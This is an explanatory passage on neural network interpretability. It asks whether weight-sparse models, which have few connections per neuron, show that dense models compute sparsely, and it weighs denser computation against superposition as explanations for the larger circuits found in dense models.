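The weight-sparse models show that a network can model at least simple Python code and children's stories with few connections per neuron. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports a few dozen. But the training forced the other connections to be zero, so these models are not evidence that ordinary training produces similarly sparse connections in some hidden basis.

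The larger circuits in dense models could mean that their computation really is denser. Ordinary training does not favor using fewer connections, and using many weak ones may be an efficient way to predict text. Two findings fit this reading. Sparse models need a lot of compute, and more training data made circuits larger even in sparse models.

Neurons and residual channels could also be the wrong units of analysis. If a dense model stores its features in superposition, as Gao and colleagues suppose, a single connection between features would be spread across many weights. The great inefficiency of sparse models also fits this explanation, because they would have to give separate neurons to features that a dense model can overlap. But neurons are sometimes good units in ordinary models. Arora and colleagues found that on the order of 100 neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement.

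Both readings predict larger neuron circuits in dense models, so the 16-fold gap does not favour either.
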